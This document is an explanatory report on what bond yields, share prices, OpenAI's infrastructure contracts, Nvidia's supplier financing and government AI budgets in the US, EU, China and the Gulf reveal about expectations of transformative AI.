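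Studies of individuals support the claim that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, which is also an investment in the future. However, Chow and colleagues found little research on risks that a whole population shares.

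### Bond yields around AI model releases

A second approach is to track how yields change when AI news arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, and used a regression to separate the effects of releases whose windows overlapped. They repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates to see how often chance alone would produce changes as large.

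Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release. It began before the release date, perhaps because outside testers had early access to some models.

Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward. Random dates would produce a result as extreme as the one for those releases about 0.7 percent of the time in a 15-day window and 4 percent of the time in a 30-day window. A different test, which makes no assumption about how companies time their releases, gives 3 and 12 percent. The other 13 releases had no clear effect. An earlier version of the analysis covered only 2023 and 2024, and the pattern continued when they added 2025, which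 makes a fluke less likely.

The study is fairly good evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but their response is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts for news of faster growth. Taken literally, the formula implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Or each release could have made an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, less likely by about 0.1 points a year. Andrews and Farboodi call these numbers surprisingly large and consider several other explanations.

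One explanation is that AI's gains go to shareholders, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. Another is that the gains go to wealthy households, which save a large share of any increase in their wealth. Andrews and Farboodi cite Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, for this mechanism. In Caballero's model, however, optimism first raises the real rate while companies are still installing new capital, and the rate is lower only once the capital is in place.

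A third possibility is that growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that good news could then lower Treasury yields by making the bonds safer. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra percentage points of growth a year would cut America's ratio of debt to GDP by about 45 percent over 30 years, and that the lower risk of default could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in rates. But if this were the main explanation, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change.

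None of these accounts explains why yields did not rise after the disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were still encouraging, though less so than the others, since forecasters still became slightly more confident on average that human-level AI would arrive before 2040. It may also matter whether the released model is open or closed. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download, and fell around releases of closed ones. Averaging over both kinds could therefore hide much of the market's response.

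### Reasons yields might stay low anyway

In a January 2023 essay that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. Markets could be wrong for a long time, because few people can profit from correcting a distant forecast. An investor who expects real rates to rise can borrow a 30-year bond, sell it and buy it back later at a lower price. If the yield jumped from 2.7 to 5.7 percent, the price of a bond that pays everything at the end would fall by 58 percent. But the investor gains only when other people change their minds, and loses money if yields fall in the meantime. An investor who correctly forecasts extinction must also collect the profit early enough to spend it. A family that expects transformative AI could save less, but few families can borrow much against income they expect in 2040.

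The gains may also go to a small group, leaving everyone else with as much reason to save as before. Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices roughly reflect investors' expectations weighted by wealth, so the expectations of the rich count for more. This answers the objection if the people who will gain from AI are already wealthy and respond by saving less, but it is less convincing if they keep saving, or if workers save more because they fear for their jobs.

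Growth might not make extra money less valuable to people, either. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that this depends on the kind of growth. A person who can buy ten times as much food and clothing has little use for another dollar, but a person who can buy a new treatment that adds healthy years may want to have saved more. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep the value of extra money high, in which case growth would leave real rates unchanged, though extinction risk would still raise them.

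Uncertainty provides a further reason to save. If consumption growth varies around its average in a bell-shaped way, the formula gains a negative term:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

With log utility, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in growth lowers the real interest rate by 0.2²/2, or two percentage points. AI could therefore raise expected growth but barely raise interest rates if it also made the future much harder to predict.

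Wachter and Wachter's model shows how large this effect can be. It assumes a 4 percent chance each year of another productivity jump like the one that current investment implies. In the limiting case where AI makes up the whole economy, these jumps add about 3.7 percentage points a year to expected consumption growth, and the simple formula with log utility would raise the safe rate by the same amount. But with moderately cautious investors, whose risk aversion is 3, the safe rate rises by only about half a point, from 3.63 to 4.16 percent. The equity premium, the extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises by about three points, from 0.39 to 3.53 percent.

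The safe rate rises so little because cautious investors care most about the years without a jump, and safe bonds still pay in those years. Shares do best after a jump, when investors are rich and value extra money least, so investors demand a higher average return on them. With a risk aversion of 1, the safe rate would rise by nearly two percentage points. If AI stayed at about 8 percent of the economy, neither rate would change much. A real yield near 3 percent is therefore compatible with much higher expected growth than the simple formula allows, if investors are cautious and think of the growth as coming from unlikely jumps.

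Other assumptions give much larger increases. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and finds that one-year rates could reach 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent otherwise. A later paper by Maresca finds that AI could lower rates while speeding up growth, and describes the two results as bracketing the theoretical possibilities, as Blockworks reports. Federal Reserve policymakers have also been debating the effect, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026). Because even the direction of the effect is unsettled, the level of real rates can rule out only a confident, widely shared expectation of explosive growth or extinction.

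### What share prices add

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond prices, though they seem a more natural place to look for belief in AI. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow and colleagues point out that interest rates affect the price of every asset, because buyers use them to discount future income. They add that extinction would make shares worthless, that governments might seize the profits of a transformative technology, and that the company that develops it might not be publicly traded.

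Faster growth can even lower share prices. If dividends grow at *g* forever, a share is worth 1/(*r* − *g*) times its yearly dividend, where *r* is the real interest rate. Suppose impatience is 1 percent and σ is 0.5, so that *r* is 1 percent plus twice the growth rate. With 2 percent growth, *r* is 5 percent and a share is worth 33 times its dividend. With 10 percent growth, *r* is 21 percent and the multiple falls to 9. If σ is 1, the higher interest rate exactly offsets the faster dividend growth, and if σ is above 1, faster growth raises the multiple.

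Wachter and Wachter use the same relationship to estimate what investors expected in May 2026, when the dividend yield on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 1.06 percent. They add an assumed equity premium of 5 percent to a 30-year real yield of 2.7 percent to get a required return of about 8 percent. Subtracting the dividend yield gives implied long-run growth in real dividends of about 7 percent a year. That is far faster than the economy has grown, but the estimate depends heavily on the premium, and it falls to 4.6 percent if the premium is 3 percent. Dividends also leave out the cash that companies return by buying back their own shares, and counting it would lower the estimate further.

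The share prices of AI companies show more clearly that investors expect large profits. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* noted that Nvidia's shares had gained about 161 percent in less than a year, as much as Chow and colleagues had said a bet on rising real rates could earn over the long term. Someone who believed in AI would have done better to buy Nvidia shares. But those shares would also rise if AI were just a very profitable business, so the gain is weak evidence that investors expect the whole economy to change. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 moved much differently from usual around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. That makes it harder to attribute the fall in bond yields to a sudden increase in shareholders' wealth.

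### Whether markets and company budgets disagree

Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five technology firms' budgets imply an extra 5 percent of GDP by 2030, or about 0.8 percentage points of growth a year. That growth would raise the real interest rate by 0.8 points under log utility, or by about 0.4 points under the weaker relationship that Chow and colleagues measured. Real yields have risen by more than either amount since 2022, so bond investors could share the expectations behind the budgets.

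Investors can't be confident in the most ambitious forecasts. Elon Musk's prediction that the economy will probably double in five or six years requires growth of 12 to 15 percent a year. If investors were sure of that, the simple formula would put real rates at 13 to 16 percent. Halperin similarly contrasts financial markets with people in San Francisco who are investing tens of billions of dollars because they believe another industrial revolution is close. Those people may be right, but they are betting against the main forecast implied by bond prices.

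AI spending can also raise bond yields directly, so the budgets and the yields are not independent evidence. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, and Halperin, who mentions a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion, thinks this is probably raising interest rates already. Real rates could therefore keep rising as the firms spend more, even if bond investors expected no extra growth and the data centres turned out to be a mistake.

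## OpenAI's infrastructure commitments and how binding they are

The five technology firms had large profits before they began buying AI chips in bulk, but OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, yet it has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of compute (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). A firm that promises far more than it can currently pay seems to be betting on very fast growth. How much it is risking depends on which promises it could drop and who would lose the money if it did.

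### The changing totals

| Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | What a new company, Stargate, intended to invest over four years |
| October 2025 | About $1 trillion | The estimated cost of more than 20 gigawatts of capacity |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | OpenAI's target for compute spending through 2030 |
| March 2026 | About $665 billion | OpenAI's purchase commitments at the end of the quarter |
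| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Projected spending on compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
| November 2026 | $730 billion | Signed compute contracts that outsiders could trace |

OpenAI's first announced total was an intention. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI promised to begin deploying $100 billion "immediately" on American data centres for its own use. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) names the initial shareholders as SoftBank (a Japanese investment company), OpenAI, Oracle and the investor MGX.

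The $1 trillion total reported in October 2025 was calculated by multiplying gigawatts of capacity by an estimated cost per gigawatt, rather than by adding up contract values. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* explains that agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave covered more than 20 gigawatts, and that OpenAI's executives estimated the cost at about $50 billion per gigawatt. Nearly half of the total came from the 10-gigawatt agreement with Nvidia, which was a letter of intent. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, said that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments".

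Tunguz, who put OpenAI's commitments at $1.15 trillion, expected the company to spend $295 billion on compute in 2030. He calculated that it would need $983 billion in revenue that year to cover this and keep the other 70 percent. OpenAI's later forecast for 2030 was $350 billion, which at the same margin would pay for only $105 billion of compute. With that revenue, it would have to accept thinner margins, spread the purchases over more years or drop some of them.

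OpenAI presented its February 2026 target of $600 billion as more moderate than its earlier totals, although those covered longer or unstated periods. Five months later, a presentation prepared for a computing deal gave a figure of $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the second figure includes infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the 43 percent increase may come from a change of definition.

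The same presentation projects that revenue will grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or 77 percent a year. At a steady growth rate, revenue over the five years would total about $760 billion, less than the cost of compute and infrastructure alone. OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion of cash over the period, and its partners are financing much of the construction. The plan therefore requires extraordinary commercial growth. But $350 billion is only about 1 percent of American GDP, so OpenAI's managers could believe every number in the presentation without expecting transformative AI.

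OpenAI itself has built very little, and other companies are doing the building. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, and that its capital expenditure for the quarter was $46 million. Oracle's campus near Abilene, Texas, was still under construction in November 2026, and the first 800 megawatts of a planned campus in Ohio are due in 2028.

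### What it costs to walk away

The table ranks forms of commitment from the cheapest to abandon to the most expensive.

| Form | What a party loses by walking away | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Some reputation | Stargate's $500 billion |
| Letter of intent | Some reputation and the time spent negotiating | Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI |
| Option | Any fee it paid; only the other side is bound | Nvidia's right to extend its support for the Ohio campus by 3.75 gigawatts |
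| Cancellable contract | A fee, or the part it cannot cancel | OpenAI's $42.4 billion of contracts with CoreWeave and Cerebras |
| Take-or-pay contract | The full minimum payment, even if it uses nothing | Anthropic's minimum-spend contracts with three cloud companies |
| Money spent | Whatever it cannot recover by resale | OpenAI's $34 billion of spending in 2025 |

OpenAI's largest contracts belong somewhere between the fourth and fifth rows, but nobody outside the companies can say where. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) traces $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts and finds no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of it. Of that $688 billion, about $300 billion is with Oracle, $250 billion is with Microsoft, and the remaining $138 billion is apparently with Amazon. The article lists about two thirds of Anthropic's contract value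 as non-cancellable. Part of the difference is due to disclosure, since Anthropic has filed for a public share sale and OpenAI has no public filing.

The AMD deal is also hard to rank because AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy its shares for one cent each. If AMD's shares trade at $200, each warrant is worth almost $200. The warrants therefore work like a discount on the chips, which makes OpenAI's order weaker evidence of how much it would spend at full price. SoftBank's commitment has become more binding, moving from the Stargate announcement to a 20-year lease under which its subsidiary SB Energy will build and own the Ohio campus and rent it to OpenAI.

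Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI shows that such letters can bind a company to very little, and that the sums in them can be a poor measure of its confidence. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (Nvidia, 2025). Two months later Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement (Newsio, 2025). In December its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the agreement was still not complete (Fortune, 2025). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, then said the sum was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). By late February Nvidia was close to investing $30 billion instead, less than a third of the September figure, according to Reuters'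 *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (2026).

Even a take-or-pay contract binds a company only as long as it can pay. Suppose a developer whose shareholders have $50 billion at stake signs a $300 billion contract that will earn them $100 billion if there is enough demand for AI. If there isn't, the developer goes bankrupt, the shareholders lose their $50 billion, and the supplier absorbs the rest of the loss. Signing makes sense for the shareholders if the chance of success is above 50/150, or 33 percent. If they had to cover the whole $300 billion, the chance would need to be above 300/400, or 75 percent.

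OpenAI's shareholders have more at stake than that, since investors value the company at $852 billion. But most of that value would disappear anyway if demand for AI collapsed, so the contracts increase the shareholders' possible loss by less than the contracts' total value. Oracle has more to fear from a default, because its contract with OpenAI equals nearly half of its $664 billion order book and it has to build the data centres first.

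### A chip maker that finances its customer

Supplier financing means that a seller helps its customer pay. Under Nvidia's September 2025 plan, for example, $100 billion spread evenly over 10 gigawatts is $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's later estimates for Ohio imply that it sells $35 billion to $47 billion of equipment for each gigawatt, or roughly $40 billion.

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for new shares.
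2. OpenAI adds $30 billion from customers, lenders or other investors and buys $40 billion of Nvidia's chips.
3. Nvidia records $40 billion of revenue and owns OpenAI shares that cost it $10 billion.

Only $30 billion of the $40 billion that OpenAI spends on chips comes from anyone other than Nvidia, although press reports could present the deal as a $10 billion vote of confidence by Nvidia and a $40 billion one by OpenAI. Nvidia also doesn't need much confidence in OpenAI to invest. If the chips cost $10 billion to make, Nvidia spends $20 billion, including its investment, and receives $40 billion, so it comes out $20 billion ahead even if its OpenAI shares prove worthless.

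That calculation assumes that OpenAI would not have bought the chips without Nvidia's money. If another customer would have paid the same price for them, the investment brings in no extra sales, and Nvidia must think the shares are worth $10 billion. Chips have been scarce in 2026, so critics of circular financing probably underrate Nvidia's investments as evidence of what it expects. But Nvidia also has a reason to keep OpenAI from switching to AMD's or Amazon's chips, however large the AI market becomes.

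For the Ohio campus, Nvidia is providing a guarantee rather than investing in OpenAI. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted a stronger company behind the lease. Rooprai and Bautzer, in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, call this one of Nvidia's largest infrastructure financing commitments. If OpenAI does not pay, Nvidia will cover defined parts of the rent and power payments and part of any fall in the site's value. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's computing systems (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, in which OpenAI is already an investor.

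Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* argues that this isn't circular financing because "OpenAI will pay the lease". That is a fair point about the cash, since Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantee if OpenAI pays. But the arrangement isn't good evidence that Nvidia or the lenders believe OpenAI will succeed. Suppose Nvidia sees a 25 percent chance that OpenAI stops paying, and expects to lose half of the $105 billion in that case because it can find other tenants. Its expected loss is about $13 billion. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of chips on the site, so it could think OpenAI quite likely to fail and still offer the guarantee. The lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit without judging OpenAI's forecasts.

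After the Wall Street Journal reported in July that Nvidia's guarantee might reach $250 billion, Nvidia's shares fell 5 percent and the company reduced its offer so that it covered about half the site, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, links the episode to worries about artificial demand for chips.

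Such arrangements are common. The Next Web reports that Nvidia spent more than $40 billion on shares in the first four months of 2026, almost all of it on companies that buy its hardware. By November, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, more than four times its record revenue for the quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI when OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

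These links matter most to anyone who treats each company's spending as separate evidence about AI demand. Suppose five companies back OpenAI, and each decision is twice as likely if demand will be enormous as if it won't. If the decisions were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 32, which would raise a 20 percent probability of enormous demand to 89 percent. If all five relied on OpenAI's own forecast, the combined ratio would be only 2 and the probability would rise to 33 percent. The right figure is somewhere between, because suppliers also see their other customers' orders.

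### Bonds, leases and separate companies

OpenAI has no debt of its own largely because its suppliers borrow to build what it will rent. Oracle said on 20 November that it had fully funded its work for OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Oracle raised the money by selling shares and bonds that month and through vendor financing, which is credit from its own suppliers. It must repay its bondholders whether or not OpenAI honours the contract.

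Leases, like purchase commitments, stay off a company's balance sheet at first. The company adds a lease when it gains use of the building. Some firms use a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that borrows money to buy chips and rents them to the developer. If the developer stops paying, the vehicle's lenders can usually take the chips but may have no claim on the developer's other assets. The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia put as much as $2 billion into xAI in 2025 through a vehicle created to buy Nvidia's processors. In August 2026 six large financial firms signed memorandums to try to raise more than $500 billion for computing built around Nvidia's hardware, though memorandums are no more binding than letters of intent.

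By late October, Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion of future spending commitments at the five technology firms, some of them unrelated to AI. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that trouble in one part of the financial system could spread more easily as a result.

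Lenders' willingness to supply this money is weaker evidence about AI than shareholders' willingness would be. A bondholder receives the same interest whether AI succeeds moderately or transforms the economy, as long as the borrower stays solvent. Microsoft could repay its bonds from sales of office software. Loans that depend on a single developer's rent are better evidence, but only if no financially stronger company has guaranteed them.

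### When Microsoft's contract depended on AGI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once tied money directly to a forecast about technology. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI licensed it only technology that preceded artificial general intelligence (AGI). The contract, which became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

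*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the later versions of the clause. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this profit test as an addition to the older definition. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

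Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

The $100 billion threshold is a poor measure of what either company believed about AGI. It applied to total profit over time, and OpenAI could earn that much in 2030 alone with a profit margin of 29 percent on its forecast revenue of $350 billion. Popular software could reach the threshold without outperforming humans at most work, and a system that did outperform them could fall short if competition kept prices low, as happened to many railways.

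A financial test makes more sense as protection against OpenAI declaring AGI too early. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's executives discussed declaring AGI upon releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Some Microsoft executives had thought the original clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft was far behind in AI in 2019 and accepted it. A Microsoft negotiator would have wanted a high threshold if they expected AGI soon, or if they thought it was decades away but feared that OpenAI would announce it anyway.

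In the April 2026 change, OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying Microsoft early if the panel verified AGI, and received a cap on the payments in exchange. Outsiders can't tell from this how likely OpenAI thought AGI was, because the companies have not published the cap. Suppose OpenAI had expected to pay $20 billion over 2029 and 2030, and saw an even chance that the panel would verify AGI before then. The right to stop would have been worth about $10 billion, and OpenAI would have gained from giving it up if the cap and the freedom to use other clouds were worth more.

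## Government spending on AI in the United States, China, Europe and the Gulf

Companies build data centres to make money. Governments may also pay for AI to strengthen their armies or to depend less on other countries, even if they never get the money back. The amounts governments announce can be as large as the companies' budgets, but often much of the money would come from outside the government.

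### From €200 billion to €2 billion

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. According to Dataconomy (2025), companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this and the EU would add the remaining €50 billion. The European Commission (2025) said its initial funding for the plan would come from existing programmes, such as the research fund Horizon Europe.

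The most expensive projects in the plan are AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI models. The EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, opened bidding for up to seven of them in July 2026. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes a €30 billion effort, with two thirds of the money coming from private investors. The partnership's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2026) shows that little of this is firm.

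| Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|
| €200 billion | All the public and private money that InvestAI hoped to mobilise |
| €30 billion | The gigafactories, public and private money together |
| €10 billion | The public part, half from the EU and half from member states |
| €2 billion | The public money that is firm, again split in half |

In the first phase, the EU will pay up to €100 million to each of four medium-sized projects and up to €200 million to each of three larger ones, for a total of up to €1 billion. Member states must at least match this. The EU would add €4 billion in the second phase, but only if its members agree on a budget for 2028 to 2034 that includes the money. The firm funding is therefore about €2 billion, or about 7 percent of the €30 billion.

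The €20 billion of private money seems to be calculated from the limit on the EU's share. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) lets the EU pay for at most 17 percent of a gigafactory's computing equipment. If €5 billion is 17 percent, the equipment costs €29.4 billion, and private investors have to supply the €19.4 billion that the EU and the member states do not. Companies had earlier expressed non-binding interest in projects worth more than €230 billion, according to Agence Europe. Bids were due on 12 November, and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026) expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

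Even the €2 billion is only partly new money. The regulation takes the EU's half from Horizon Europe and two other existing programmes, and it allows member states to pay their half out of EU recovery funds, so some of the national contributions could also come from the EU.

Governments will also pay slowly, because they are buying computing time instead of giving grants. Payments begin when a gigafactory opens, up to 18 months after the contract is signed, and continue for five years. The total of €2 billion is about what the five large American technology firms together spend on capital in a day.

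### Research, defence and chips in the United States

The US government spent about $3.9 billion on AI research in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The White House requested only $2.8 billion for 2026, but Congress decides the budget, and it largely preserved core research funding, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

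The total also depends on which programmes are counted as AI spending. About 44 percent of the 2025 figure comes from programmes whose main purpose is not AI. More than half of that share, $976 million, is at the National Institutes of Health, much of it for managing and analysing large datasets. Counting only programmes devoted to AI gives $2.4 billion.

The US budget requests for 2027 favour hardware and defence. The Pentagon asked for $4.2 billion, as much as all federal AI research funding in 2025, for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", a programme that had no funding in the two previous years. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* notes that all of this money depends on a special budget bill rather than the Pentagon's ordinary yearly funding. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, reports that the White House also requested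 $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and proposed cutting non-defence research by 10 percent. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* objects that private capital cannot replace the public science that would lose funding.

The largest American subsidy went to chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act set aside $39 billion for them and created a tax credit. The subsidy is weak evidence of what legislators expect from current AI, because the factories also make chips for cars and weapons, and Congress passed the law in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2025 the government turned some of the money into an investment when it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already awarded as grants.

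US federal spending on AI research is about half a percent of the five technology firms' capital spending. The National Science and Technology Council describes federal research as a complement to industry's investments. Even a government that expected transformative AI would have little reason to pay for data centres that companies were already building, so the low spending doesn't show that the government expects little from AI.

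### State funds in China and the Gulf

China does not publish a single total for government spending on AI. Its best-known state fund invests in chips, and the third phase of that fund began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) in capital. In January 2025 the chip fund helped set up a separate AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, so adding the two together counts some of the money twice. In March 2025 officials announced a venture fund that they hoped would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) from local governments and private investors over 20 years, which would average about $7 billion a year. A private hedge fund, not the state, financed DeepSeek, the Chinese company that most alarmed American investors.

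The Gulf figures are larger and less certain. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It also cites a plan by HUMAIN, a Saudi state company, to invest more than $100 billion in data centres that would use 2,200 megawatts. At $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, those data centres would cost $88 billion to $110 billion, so the Saudi figure is a realistic price, though this doesn't show that HUMAIN has the money.

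The Emirati figure includes investment abroad as well as at home. The government of Abu Dhabi backs MGX, one of Stargate's first shareholders, so the same dollars can count as Emirati public investment in one table and American private investment in another. A fund that buys shares in a foreign AI company may simply want a good return to replace income from oil.

### Why national totals are hard to compare

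China's chip fund is worth $47.5 billion at market exchange rates, and about twice that when adjusted for what a yuan buys inside China. The higher figure is fairer for engineers' salaries and buildings, and the lower one for imported machines, which cost about the same everywhere. A good comparison would require knowing how much of the fund is spent on imported machines.

State ownership also makes government spending hard to compare between countries. Six large state-owned banks supplied about a third of the chip fund's capital. The same investment by an American bank would count as private, even though the American and Chinese banks might all be seeking a profit.

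Some government spending on AI is secret. The US National Science and Technology Council lists the National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' research office among the participants in its programme, but its budget tables have no line for either. China reveals even less about its military research.

Local government support for AI is easy to miss. Chinese cities offer AI companies cheap land and subsidised computing, and many American states exempt data centres from sales tax. These exemptions reduce state revenue but don't appear in any list of AI spending.

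Counting private money as national effort distorts accounts of government AI spending more than anything else. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate of $285.9 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025, which is 68 times federal spending on AI research. Politicians have an incentive to blur the difference. Stargate, for example, was a private venture, but its founders announced it at the White House.

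### Four motives for the same data centre

A government could pay for the same data centre for any of these reasons, and each requires a different belief about AI.

| Motive | What the government must believe |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | AI will be useful enough to repay the cost in output or tax revenue |
| Military advantage | AI may decide some future conflicts, or a rival may think so |
| Independence | AI is already useful enough that losing access to it would hurt |
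| Prestige | Voters or other countries will be impressed |

In Europe's law, the Council of the European Union writes that the next frontier models are "expected to unlock a leap forward in capabilities" and that regions able to build them will lead in innovation. This is a strong claim about growth, but it falls well short of predicting another industrial revolution.

The same law also mentions strategic autonomy. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that European leaders fear foreign technology could be "weaponized" against them. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. International users did not regain access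 to the more popular model until 1 July.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. They were insuring against losing access, which made sense even if they didn't expect satellite navigation to become much more powerful.

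The same reasoning could justify Europe's AI spending even if AI never improved again. If there is a 5 percent chance that Europe loses access to American models in the next decade, and this would cost it €100 billion, the expected loss is €5 billion. A European alternative that prevented half of the damage would be worth €2.5 billion, more than the public money firmly committed to the gigafactories.

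The gigafactories would provide only part of this insurance, since their chips will be mostly American. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. Bidders must plan to run European software within four years of opening, but European chips are optional. Installed chips would keep working if Washington cut off sales, so the gigafactories would help more if Europe suddenly lost access to a model than during a long chip embargo.

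American officials talk more about rivals. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) quotes a White House memo warning that "American dominance is not guaranteed" because adversaries were mobilising their whole nations. A government that thinks AI will probably disappoint may still spend heavily in case a more optimistic rival is right. Like the budgets that followed Japan's Fifth Generation project, large budgets in Washington, Beijing and Brussels are therefore not independent judgments of AI's prospects.

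Prestige is the hardest motive to detect because no government admits to it. A government seeking prestige would probably advertise the size of a plan more than its results. Dataconomy describes InvestAI as the world's largest public-private partnership for trustworthy AI, which fits this pattern, but a government trying to attract investors would also advertise a plan's size.

### Whether a country can build its own frontier model

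Woodward and Rogoyski argue that almost no country outside the United States and China can build and maintain its own frontier model. They cite estimates that those two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all 50 of the top-ranked models. The cost of a given level of performance falls quickly, so another government could build a model that matches the previous year's best. But to stay near the frontier, it would have to keep increasing its budget, and it would need expertise that it could not get through funding alone.

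Europe's own figures support them. At full size, the seven gigafactories must contain computing power equal to at least 600,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 550,000 current-generation chips. Europe could easily afford one $1 billion training run, but Anthropic spends almost $40 billion a year on compute, more than the €30 billion that Europe hopes to raise over several years.

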